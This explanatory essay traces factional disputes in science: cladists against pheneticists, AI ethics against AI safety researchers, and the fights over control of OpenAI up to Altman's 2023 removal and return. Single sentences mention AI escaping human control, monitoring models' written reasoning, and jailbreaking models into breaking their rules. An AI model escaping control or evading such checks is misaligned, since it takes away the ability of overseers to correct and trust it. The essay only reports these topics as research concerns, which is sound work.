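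This works only under certain conditions. Credit has to come from people who use the work, not just from allies who praise it or a patron who pays for it. Rivals must be able to see the data and methods and have the means to check them. They also need to agree on what counts as a mistake, which systematists did only in part. A rival from any school could point out a miscount of the bones in a lizard's foot, but anatomical evidence couldn't settle what a classification was for. Finally, some people must be able to change sides, or criticism will have no effect.

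### Do older scientists resist longer?

The physicist Max Planck doubted that many scientists change sides. He wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this idea in a 1978 article in *Science*, using the reception of Darwin's theory. They compared the ages of 67 British scientists with whether and when each accepted that species evolve. Older scientists were slightly more likely to hold out, but age explained less than 10% of the variation.

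The test covers one country and one idea, evolution. That idea was easier to accept than natural selection, Darwin's explanation for it, which many of the converts still doubted. But findings from other fields are similar. Age only weakly predicted whether economic historians accepted statistical methods, and older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. Planck may still have been right on a separate question, that the death of a leading scientist can open a field to new people.

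### Objections to Hull's account

Koertge points out in *The Function of Credit in Hull's Evolutionary Model of Science* that most philosophers who borrow from Darwin do so casually, but Hull took the comparison between science and evolution seriously and defined its terms abstractly. In Mishler's summary, a research group corresponds to a species and an idea to a trait. Groups grow by recruiting students and uncommitted colleagues, sometimes split, and die out when nobody joins.

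Hull's reasoning may be circular, because he took his concepts from biology and his evidence from biologists, some of whom were arguing about those very concepts. Mishler, a systematist, raised this worry but judged the approach basically sound, as long as one allows for the differences between genes and ideas. Parents pass their genes on directly, but students have to work out an idea from what their teacher says, writes and does. Bradie, in *The Evolution of Scientific Lineages*, noted that Hull's history and his theory support each other, which makes it hard to use the history as an independent test. Hull also had no comparable field without factions, so he could not measure whether factions made systematics advance faster.

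Farris, a leading cladist and one of Hull's subjects, called the book "heavily fictionalized" in *Processed science* (2018) and accused Hull of suppressing or altering information unfavourable to the pheneticists. Farris witnessed the debates but also had a stake in how people remember them, and Hull had expected complaints of this kind, so the accusation alone doesn't show which of them was right.

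Hull may also have exaggerated the division by concentrating on a few leading theorists. Sokal was a pheneticist, but in 1965 he and Joseph Camin published a method for working out the branching order of a family tree, an early form of the parsimony analysis that cladists later adopted. Most systematists were less partisan than the theorists and could borrow from both schools. The field may therefore owe some of its progress to people who ignored the factions, and Hull's theory does little to explain that progress.

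### After the cladists won

The cladists founded the Willi Hennig Society in 1980 and its journal, *Cladistics*, in 1985. This segmentation did not isolate them, because systematists outside the society also adopted Hennig's rule for recognising relatives. *#ParsimonyGate* (2016), a blog post by a self-described reformed "hardcore" cladist, applies the word "cladist" to nearly everyone who works out how organisms are related, whatever statistics they use. The only exceptions are people who still go by overall similarity, who might group bats with birds because both have wings and warm blood. Many members of the Hennig Society use the word only for people who infer evolutionary trees by parsimony.

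The next quarrel was over whether to use parsimony or statistical methods. Supporters of statistical methods start with a model of how features or DNA change over time. They then look for the tree that would make the observed data most probable (maximum likelihood) or calculate how probable each tree is (Bayesian methods). Their best-known argument against parsimony comes from the biologist Joseph Felsenstein, who showed in 1978 that parsimony can be statistically inconsistent. This means more data can make a researcher more certain of the wrong tree.

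Felsenstein's example has four species and features with two possible states. In the true tree, A and B are neighbours and so are C and D, and a short branch joins the two pairs. Suppose A and C evolve quickly, so that a feature changes with probability p (below one half) on the branch leading to each of them, and with a smaller probability q on each of the other three branches. A and C will sometimes change to the same state by coincidence and so look related. With enough data, parsimony gives the wrong tree whenever

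p² > q(1 − q).

If p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.09. About 12% of features then pair A with C, and only 7% correctly pair A with B.

Defenders of parsimony accept the mathematics but deny that it settles anything. In *Systematics and Parsimony*, a 2019 lecture, Brower replies that any method can fail this way if the data don't fit its assumptions. Nobody knows the true tree for real species, so nobody can tell when a method has failed. He adds that in early simulations parsimony usually found the right tree unless the branches differed extremely in length. Like Farris (1983), he defends parsimony as a rule for interpreting evidence and does not claim that evolution takes the shortest route. Each similarity between species that a tree can't explain by common descent requires an extra assumption, and he thinks researchers should make as few as possible.

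In January 2016 the editors of *Cladistics*, who included Brower, made this view journal policy in an editorial. They declared parsimony the journal's "epistemological paradigm" and told authors to analyse their data with it. If other methods gave the same result, authors should present the parsimony tree. Authors who preferred a different tree could still present it, but had to be ready to defend it "on philosophical grounds". Brower says the editors mainly wanted to reduce the large number of submissions from people attracted by the journal's high citation score, whose work had little to do with its purpose.

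Critics on social media were furious. The evolutionary biologist Jonathan Eisen attacked the editorial in a post called *cladistics journal drops science for dogma* (2016). Others called parsimony a religion, and one said libraries should cancel their subscriptions because the journal was not science. Both sides were doing what Gieryn called boundary work, with the editors deciding what belonged in cladistics and their critics deciding what belonged in science. But the editors had not banned other methods, and researchers who preferred those methods could publish in plenty of other journals.

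Brower also offers evidence that the choice of method rarely matters. He and a colleague, Rindal, looked at published papers that had used both parsimony and a statistical model. In more than 99% of cases, the researchers did not think any difference between the results was worth mentioning. Brower concludes that the models add nothing. However, researchers can overlook differences or leave them out, and two methods that agree can both be wrong. The result also weakens the case for the editorial, because a journal gains little by insisting on one method if the two nearly always agree.

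Other defenders of parsimony have tested it on their opponents' terms. *Weighted parsimony outperforms other methods of phylogenetic inference* (Goloboff, Torres and Arias, *Cladistics*, 2018) used statistical models suited to anatomical features and reported that weighted parsimony, which gives less weight to features that seem to have changed often, did better than its rivals. Supporters of statistical methods can rerun the comparison or dispute its models. Hull's theory depends on checks of this kind, which a demand for philosophical grounds does not make possible.

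## AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers

AI ethics and AI safety researchers have less in common than the rival schools of systematists, who published in the same journal and argued about the same animals. Ethics researchers draw on sociology and law as well as computer science, while many safety researchers have links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Both groups tend to think that technology companies take too little responsibility for their products, but since 2023 they have often treated each other as opponents too.

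### Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, submitted a conference paper called "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with five colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington. The title compares large language models to parrots that string words together by probability, without understanding them.

The draft covered four risks, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Training large models takes a lot of electricity and money. Nobody can check all the text that goes into them for racist or sexist language. Work on ever larger models takes effort away from AI that might understand language or need less data. Finally, people trust fluent text even when it is wrong. In 2017, for example, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good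 morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and police arrested him.

Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper, and on 2 December she announced that the company had forced her out. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had only asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday. According to Fortune (2020), she said her managers had called one of her messages "inconsistent with the duties of a manager" and dismissed her immediately. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest.

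Dean also complained that the paper ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased, and that Google had only a day to review it. The draft did mention some of that work and cited 128 sources. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. His remark suggests that Google treated this paper unusually, though it doesn't establish why. Neither side denies that Google asked its employees to withdraw a paper criticizing a technology it used in its search engine.

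This quarrel gave ethics researchers a reason to distrust anyone close to a technology company, although safety researchers had no part in it. Bender, who had tenure, feared that other critics would now keep quiet. She pointed out that many of the best people in AI ethics worked for such companies because the companies had the money.

### The pause letter and the reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It proposed that labs and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.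 The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not ask for a pause on all AI research or on products already on sale.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper first among its evidence that AI poses "profound risks to society and humanity". The letter also referred to "powerful digital minds", although the paper had warned against mistaking language models for minds. Four of the paper's authors rejected the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) supported a few of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but objected to its "fearmongering and AI hype".

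Gebru and her colleagues thought the danger came from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data without permission, filling the internet with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also wanted the people most affected, such as migrants, artists and gig workers, to have a say. They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the belief that an action's effect on the distant future is among the most important things about it.

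Their complaint that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" was too strong. The institute had raised propaganda and job losses, and had called for legal liability for harm caused by AI. But it had left out discrimination, the mistreatment of data workers and the use of people's work without permission, which mattered most to these critics. That October, the institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a second letter calling for policies against both present and future harms.

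The critics also asked who gained from the letter. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the reply, told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* identified the Musk Foundation as a major donor. However, the pause would have been costly for labs that observed it. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023 was easier to criticize on these grounds. According to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, more than 350 people signed it, including Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and it didn't ask their companies to do anything in particular.

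### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres then extended the criticism of longtermism to six related movements. They coined the name TESCREAL in 2023, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings
- extropianism and cosmism, two similar visions of new kinds of minds spreading through space
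- singularitarianism, which expects superhuman AI fairly soon
- rationalism, the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason better
- effective altruism and longtermism

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises Gebru and Torres's argument against the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. They trace the values behind this race to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They say the eugenicists' racism and contempt for disabled people are still widespread among those building AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They conclude that researchers should stop pursuing a system that is supposed to know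 everything and instead build systems for defined tasks, for which they can write safety protocols.

The theory puts Yudkowsky, who wants AI development shut down, in the same group as Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay causes deaths. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan considers this grouping the most useful part of the theory. Both men assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Outsiders may not notice these assumptions, and insiders may forget they are controversial.

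Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Globaia's digest of the paper includes a similar qualification and adds that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these movements. Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years has reason to worry about it without caring about the distant future.

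This is right for people who think the danger is large and close. Brennan's own discussion of climate change shows that philosophy matters more when the estimated risk is small. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan says a risk of that size should lead most people to give climate change slightly more priority, but should lead longtermists to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes.

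The eugenics argument has a different weakness, because the origins of an idea don't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers studying biased algorithms use routinely. A history of prejudice could explain why a movement overlooks some people's interests and is a good reason to look for such failures, but it can't show whether anyone will be able to control advanced AI. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) suggests separating the general idea of AI safety from particular versions of it, so that critics can attack a version without rejecting the idea.

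The advice to build systems for defined tasks doesn't depend on the history either, and some of the accused want something close to it. Brennan notes that Torres, like Yudkowsky, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

### What each side complains about

Bristow and his colleagues collected the two groups' complaints from news stories, blogs and social media. They warn that the usual descriptions of both groups are stereotypes, and that many people fit neither.

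Ethics researchers complain most often that speculation about extinction draws money, talent and political attention away from people whom AI is harming now. This would be a serious problem even if the speculation were reasonable, since budgets and legislative sessions are limited. Safety researchers reply that the two kinds of concern need not compete.

Each group also complains that the other treats it with contempt. Safety advocates have dismissed work on bias as "pet issues" or as a fight over status. Ethics researchers have called the fear of extinction a fetish and a pseudo-religion, and one critic described language models as "spicy autocorrect". Ethics researchers add that companies punished some of them for raising concerns and now invest in preventing hypothetical disasters.

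Funding is harder to judge because the groups disagree about whether an imbalance exists. Coefficient Giving's funding for work on the risks of advanced AI totals at least $530 million. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that mostly concerns present harms. We can't tell from these figures which group has more, because they cover different periods and leave out money from companies, which pay for both kinds of research.

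Ethics researchers also argue that talk of extinction helps AI companies. It makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It also lets executives call for rules on future systems while avoiding questions about copyright, pay and surveillance. Bristow and colleagues accept that companies benefit in these ways, and say that some ethics researchers would be more willing to cooperate if safety researchers admitted it. Safety researchers could do so without giving up their main claim.

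Safety researchers mainly complain that their critics ignore a possible catastrophe without showing that it is unlikely. Some compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editors wanted to discuss "actual risks" instead. But a risk is by definition something that may not happen, and a person needs some reason to think it is small before they can safely set it aside.

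These complaints reflect an underlying disagreement about whether AI could escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect this to become possible if the technology keeps improving, while ethics researchers generally think the chance is negligible in the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in their values. Ethics researchers tend to put the people who are worst off first, while safety researchers tend to count everyone equally, including future generations. Either difference would be enough to make them rank the same problems differently.

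### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the two groups are. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched any of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "racial bias". Many of these papers were about something else, so they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the 6,442 whose main subject was AI safety or ethics. They checked 120 of its decisions by hand and agreed with nearly all of them.

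They then gave each paper a score:

score = number of safety terms ÷ number of safety and ethics terms combined.

Papers with a score of 1 counted as pure safety (2,874 papers), those with a score of 0 as pure ethics (2,959), and those in between as mixed (609). Authors received scores in the same way, based on all their papers. The analysis of collaboration covered the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

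Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. If two groups of roughly equal size chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50%. They also linked papers that shared an author, and 71.2% of those links were between papers on the same side.

The first figure probably exaggerates the separation. Co-authors get part of their scores from the papers they wrote together, so their labels will tend to match even if neither cares which side the other is on. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling also removes this built-in resemblance, so the comparison can't correct for it. The figure also obscures how many people work in both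 fields. Mixed authors made up 51% of those in the analysis, and the published percentages are consistent with a count that assigns them to one side or the other.

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. They report in their abstract that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections, but their detailed results count authors, and the 5% of authors with the most collaborators accounted for 88.1% of the chains. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%, so the division between the groups adds less than two percentage points. Contact between them looks fragile mainly because a few very active people hold the whole network together.

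The evidence on distances between researchers is also less clear than the abstract suggests. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could do so. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

Co-authorship can show who works together, but its absence is weak evidence of hostility. People usually write papers with colleagues, students, or others who have similar training. A sociologist who studies hiring software and an engineer who studies reward functions may respect each other but have no reason to write a paper together. Rivals may also read each other's work closely, which co-authorship doesn't record. The labels describe research topics rather than loyalties, so a person who studies jailbreaking (tricking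 a model into breaking its rules) counts as a safety researcher whether or not they fear extinction. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but their data can't separate these causes.

The way Bristow and his colleagues handled their sources is more direct evidence of hostility. They withheld some references, partly to protect individuals, and because the topic was sensitive, they didn't name anyone who had commented on their drafts.

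### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the distraction claim in three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

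The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions on one topic: the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content but not tone. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be.

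The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not comparable | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not comparable | +0.12 |
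| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible without consistently reducing concern about immediate harm. The main exception was in the second study, where concern about immediate harm fell by 0.42, a change that just missed statistical significance after the correction. The distraction claim predicts such a fall, but the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in every group of the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

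A commentator on the safety side wrote in the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present problems. The experiments measured reactions to five headlines, not to months of news coverage. Participants could also rate themselves as very worried about everything, whereas newspapers and foundations have to divide limited space and money between issues.

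Many ethics researchers were more concerned about funders and lawmakers than about the public, and these experiments did not test what either group does. Governments' record in 2023 and 2024 is mixed. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that President Biden's executive order on AI covered civil rights and jobs as well as biological weapons. The British government's AI summit, held within days of the order, focused on existential risk. Vice President Kamala Harris objected to this focus there, asking whether an abusive partner's deepfake photographs were not "existential" for the woman he threatened. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses, but the governor vetoed it.

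None of this shows what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would follow particular budgets and committees over time and check whether work on present harms fell more in those that took up extinction risk than in similar ones that did not.

Safety campaigners may have practical reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for talking about closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If they are right, the two groups may compete to represent the same worries.

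### Attempts to connect the two fields

Bristow and his colleagues propose five remedies. Institutions could give different departments responsibility for different harms. People from both groups could work together on policies they already agree on, such as restrictions on deepfakes made without consent. Researchers could test disputed claims, and members of each group could say publicly when they agree with the other. Finally, governments and companies could give the public more say in how AI develops.

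The first remedy would prevent one concern from displacing another on the agenda, but someone would still have to divide the money between departments. The fourth costs almost nothing and could correct false impressions, since moderates often assume that everyone else on their side is more extreme. However, moderates would have to risk their standing with allies, and some people in the dispute reject any attempt at reconciliation.

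Researchers from the two groups have tried working together on a small scale. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes a workshop that members of both attended. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT argued there that a standard safety problem also supports a demand of ethics researchers. An AI system that pursues an imperfect measure of what people want can do serious damage, so it matters whose wishes the measure leaves out. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an experiment in which members of the public helped write the principles for training a model. The resulting model did modestly better on some tests of bias than one trained on principles written by researchers.

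*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, March 2026) proposes connecting the two fields through problems that both already study. It sets aside two other approaches, connecting the communities themselves and reconciling their moral and political views, because these would need extensive sociological research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think shared work on problems could later bring the communities closer, and they consider it better than attacking the other side, ignoring it, or attending the same conferences without discussing the disagreements.

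Two researchers compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers to find problems that both fields share. The ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences. The safety papers came from an earlier collection and from the websites of labs, institutes and individual researchers. One of the two then assigned each paper up to three risks and three remedies from a long list.

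Researchers have identified seven risks that both AI ethics and AI safety researchers study, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and systems that nobody can explain. The two fields often study these risks for different reasons. Ethics researchers want AI systems' decisions explained so that people can challenge bad ones and hold someone accountable, while safety researchers want to understand a system well enough to prevent it from failing. Both would benefit from better ways to see what happens inside a model, so they could share tools without agreeing about the risk of human extinction.

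Each group uses some methods that the other rarely does. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no ethics researchers doing this.

They also used software to compare the meaning of the abstracts, and found that the two sets of papers had become more similar, mainly because safety papers had moved towards ethics. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Their sorting method may also overstate the overlap, because they counted any paper from an ethics conference as ethics, even if a safety researcher wrote it.

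The proposal is most useful where both groups need the same evidence or tools, but it can't help them decide which harm to fund research on next. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the groups will sometimes recommend incompatible measures, and that compromise can then weaken rules that ought to be strict. They call for a way to identify when such cases require political negotiation instead of cooperation, but they do not offer one.

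## The struggles for control of OpenAI

Since 2017, OpenAI's leaders have fought repeatedly over who should have final authority. Ethics and safety researchers can disagree for years because neither group needs the other's permission to work, but OpenAI's leaders had to share one supply of computing power and make a single decision about each release. Most of those who lost these fights left, and many of them founded or joined a competitor.

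Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company. The witnesses testified under oath, but several had money or a reputation at stake.

### Musk's bid for control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit because its founders feared what might happen if a single person or for-profit company controlled advanced AI. Musk was the main early donor. He gave $38 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), though he has put the figure at $44 million.

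By 2017 the founders thought they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, but they couldn't agree on who should control it. Musk wanted either to hold a majority stake or to have his car company, Tesla, absorb OpenAI. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, refused. Musk had the money but could not take over without their consent, and in February 2018 he left the board. He publicly cited a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's work on AI.

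At the 2026 trial, both sides said they had been protecting OpenAI's mission. Musk presented himself as the defender of the company's original commitment to safety, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. He recalled that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control after he died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Sutskever had admired Musk, but said Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me".

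Both sides were willing to seek profit in 2017, so the quarrel was mainly about control. The Republic quotes a diary entry from that year in which Brockman considered switching to a for-profit company and wrote, "Making the money for us sounds great and all". Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the case, also saw evidence that Musk had himself considered making OpenAI a for-profit company.

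OpenAI then had to find another source of money. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion over the next four years and supplied the computers.

### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, a senior research leader at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020. He, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded Anthropic the next year. The usual explanation is that they did not trust OpenAI's leaders on safety.

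Sutskever also described a struggle over jobs, writing in a 2023 memo that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. When lawyers questioned him in October 2025, he said that the demands seemed unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright, but he admitted that he did not know exactly what Amodei had asked for. Sutskever also stayed at OpenAI when Amodei left, so his account needs confirmation from someone on Amodei's side.

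The two explanations are compatible, since people who distrust the way their leaders handle a dangerous technology have good reason to want those leaders replaced. Altman and the board had formal authority, and they had money and computers through Microsoft. Amodei's group had experience training large models, and its members trusted one another. That was enough to attract its own investors, after which neither side had to persuade the other.

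### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the for-profit company and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Microsoft and the other investors had no vote. The six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent members: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

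Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he was waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several members left the board. The independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo in a self-deleting email. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions.

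Toner had annoyed both Altman and Sutskever. In October she and two colleagues published a paper on how AI companies and governments can show that their promises are sincere. They praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, and suggested that the release of ChatGPT had led other companies to cut corners. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He and Altman discussed whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported her departure. A few weeks later he and Toner voted together to remove Altman, so the directors can't have been a fixed faction.

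On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Fortune (2023) reported that they also removed Brockman as chair and that he resigned within hours.

According to Sutskever, Toner told the other directors on Saturday 18 November about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether she or Anthropic had suggested it. He remembered a call, on Saturday or Sunday, in which Dario and Daniela Amodei were enthusiastic but raised practical obstacles, and the idea was soon abandoned. Sutskever opposed it and recalled Toner as the most supportive director.

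OpenAI's executives also warned the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. The nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, so her answer was defensible in principle, but it can't have reassured people whose jobs and savings depended on the company. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup".

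On Sunday 19 November, talks about Altman's return failed, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. According to Good Morning America, Microsoft announced late that night that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department.

On Monday 20 November, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Microsoft had promised them jobs. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he was trying to save the company.

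On Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. When OpenAI announced the new board, it also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat.

The employees' letter is poor evidence of how much they trusted Altman. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis endangered that sale. Some signers had other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term safety, told the jury she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She believed Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart, according to a trial report carried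 by Sarkari Forms. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, had similar fears. She testified that she wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not stop the staff from leaving. Microsoft had no vote on the board but could offer every employee a job and the computers needed to do it. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly backed Altman, according to Fortune (2024). The directors might have held out longer if they had explained themselves better, because employees knew Altman and had been given only one sentence about his candour to justify his dismissal.

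### Safety, honesty or power?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, which says that the old board had acted within its powers but too quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported that the firm also ruled out unsafe products, overly fast development and money problems as causes.

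The directors who commissioned the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, which is a reason for caution about its findings. But the findings did not entirely favour him. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). Toner's later testimony fits the finding about trust. She said there was no single cause, and described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

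Safety may still have played a part in the board's conflict with Altman. Sutskever's memo partly concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to pass OpenAI's internal safety review before release. He accused Altman of misleading Murati about what Jason Kwon, a company lawyer, had said on the question. If this was true, Altman lied about a safety procedure, and the complaint could reasonably be classed as one about honesty or about safety. Directors who can't trust the chief executive's word can't tell whether the company is being careful. McCauley testified that she doubted whether the board was really overseeing the for-profit company at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher".

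The evidence that Altman was dishonest is weaker than the number of accusers suggests, because they were not independent of one another. Sutskever got the GPT-4 Turbo story from Murati. He never asked Kwon about it and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He also repeated secondhand stories about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't checked the one about Brockman, he said, "It didn't occur to me." But Murati, who had worked closely with Altman, testified from her own experience that he told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her. Altman denied being dishonest.

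In 2025 Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He had little to gain by criticising its chief executive, so that part of his testimony is more credible. His account of Toner and the proposed merger suited OpenAI better. At the same deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about the links between Toner, Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei, apparently to suggest that Toner favoured Anthropic for personal reasons. Those links are real, but they don't establish why Toner voted as she did. Sutskever voted the same way despite strongly opposing a merger.

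Ambition also played a part. Sutskever waited for a favourable majority on the board, and one of his complaints was that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The best-supported account is that the directors acted because they no longer believed Altman, and that this worried them more because of what OpenAI was building. The balance of power determined when they could act and forced them to reverse their decision.

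### The end of Superalignment

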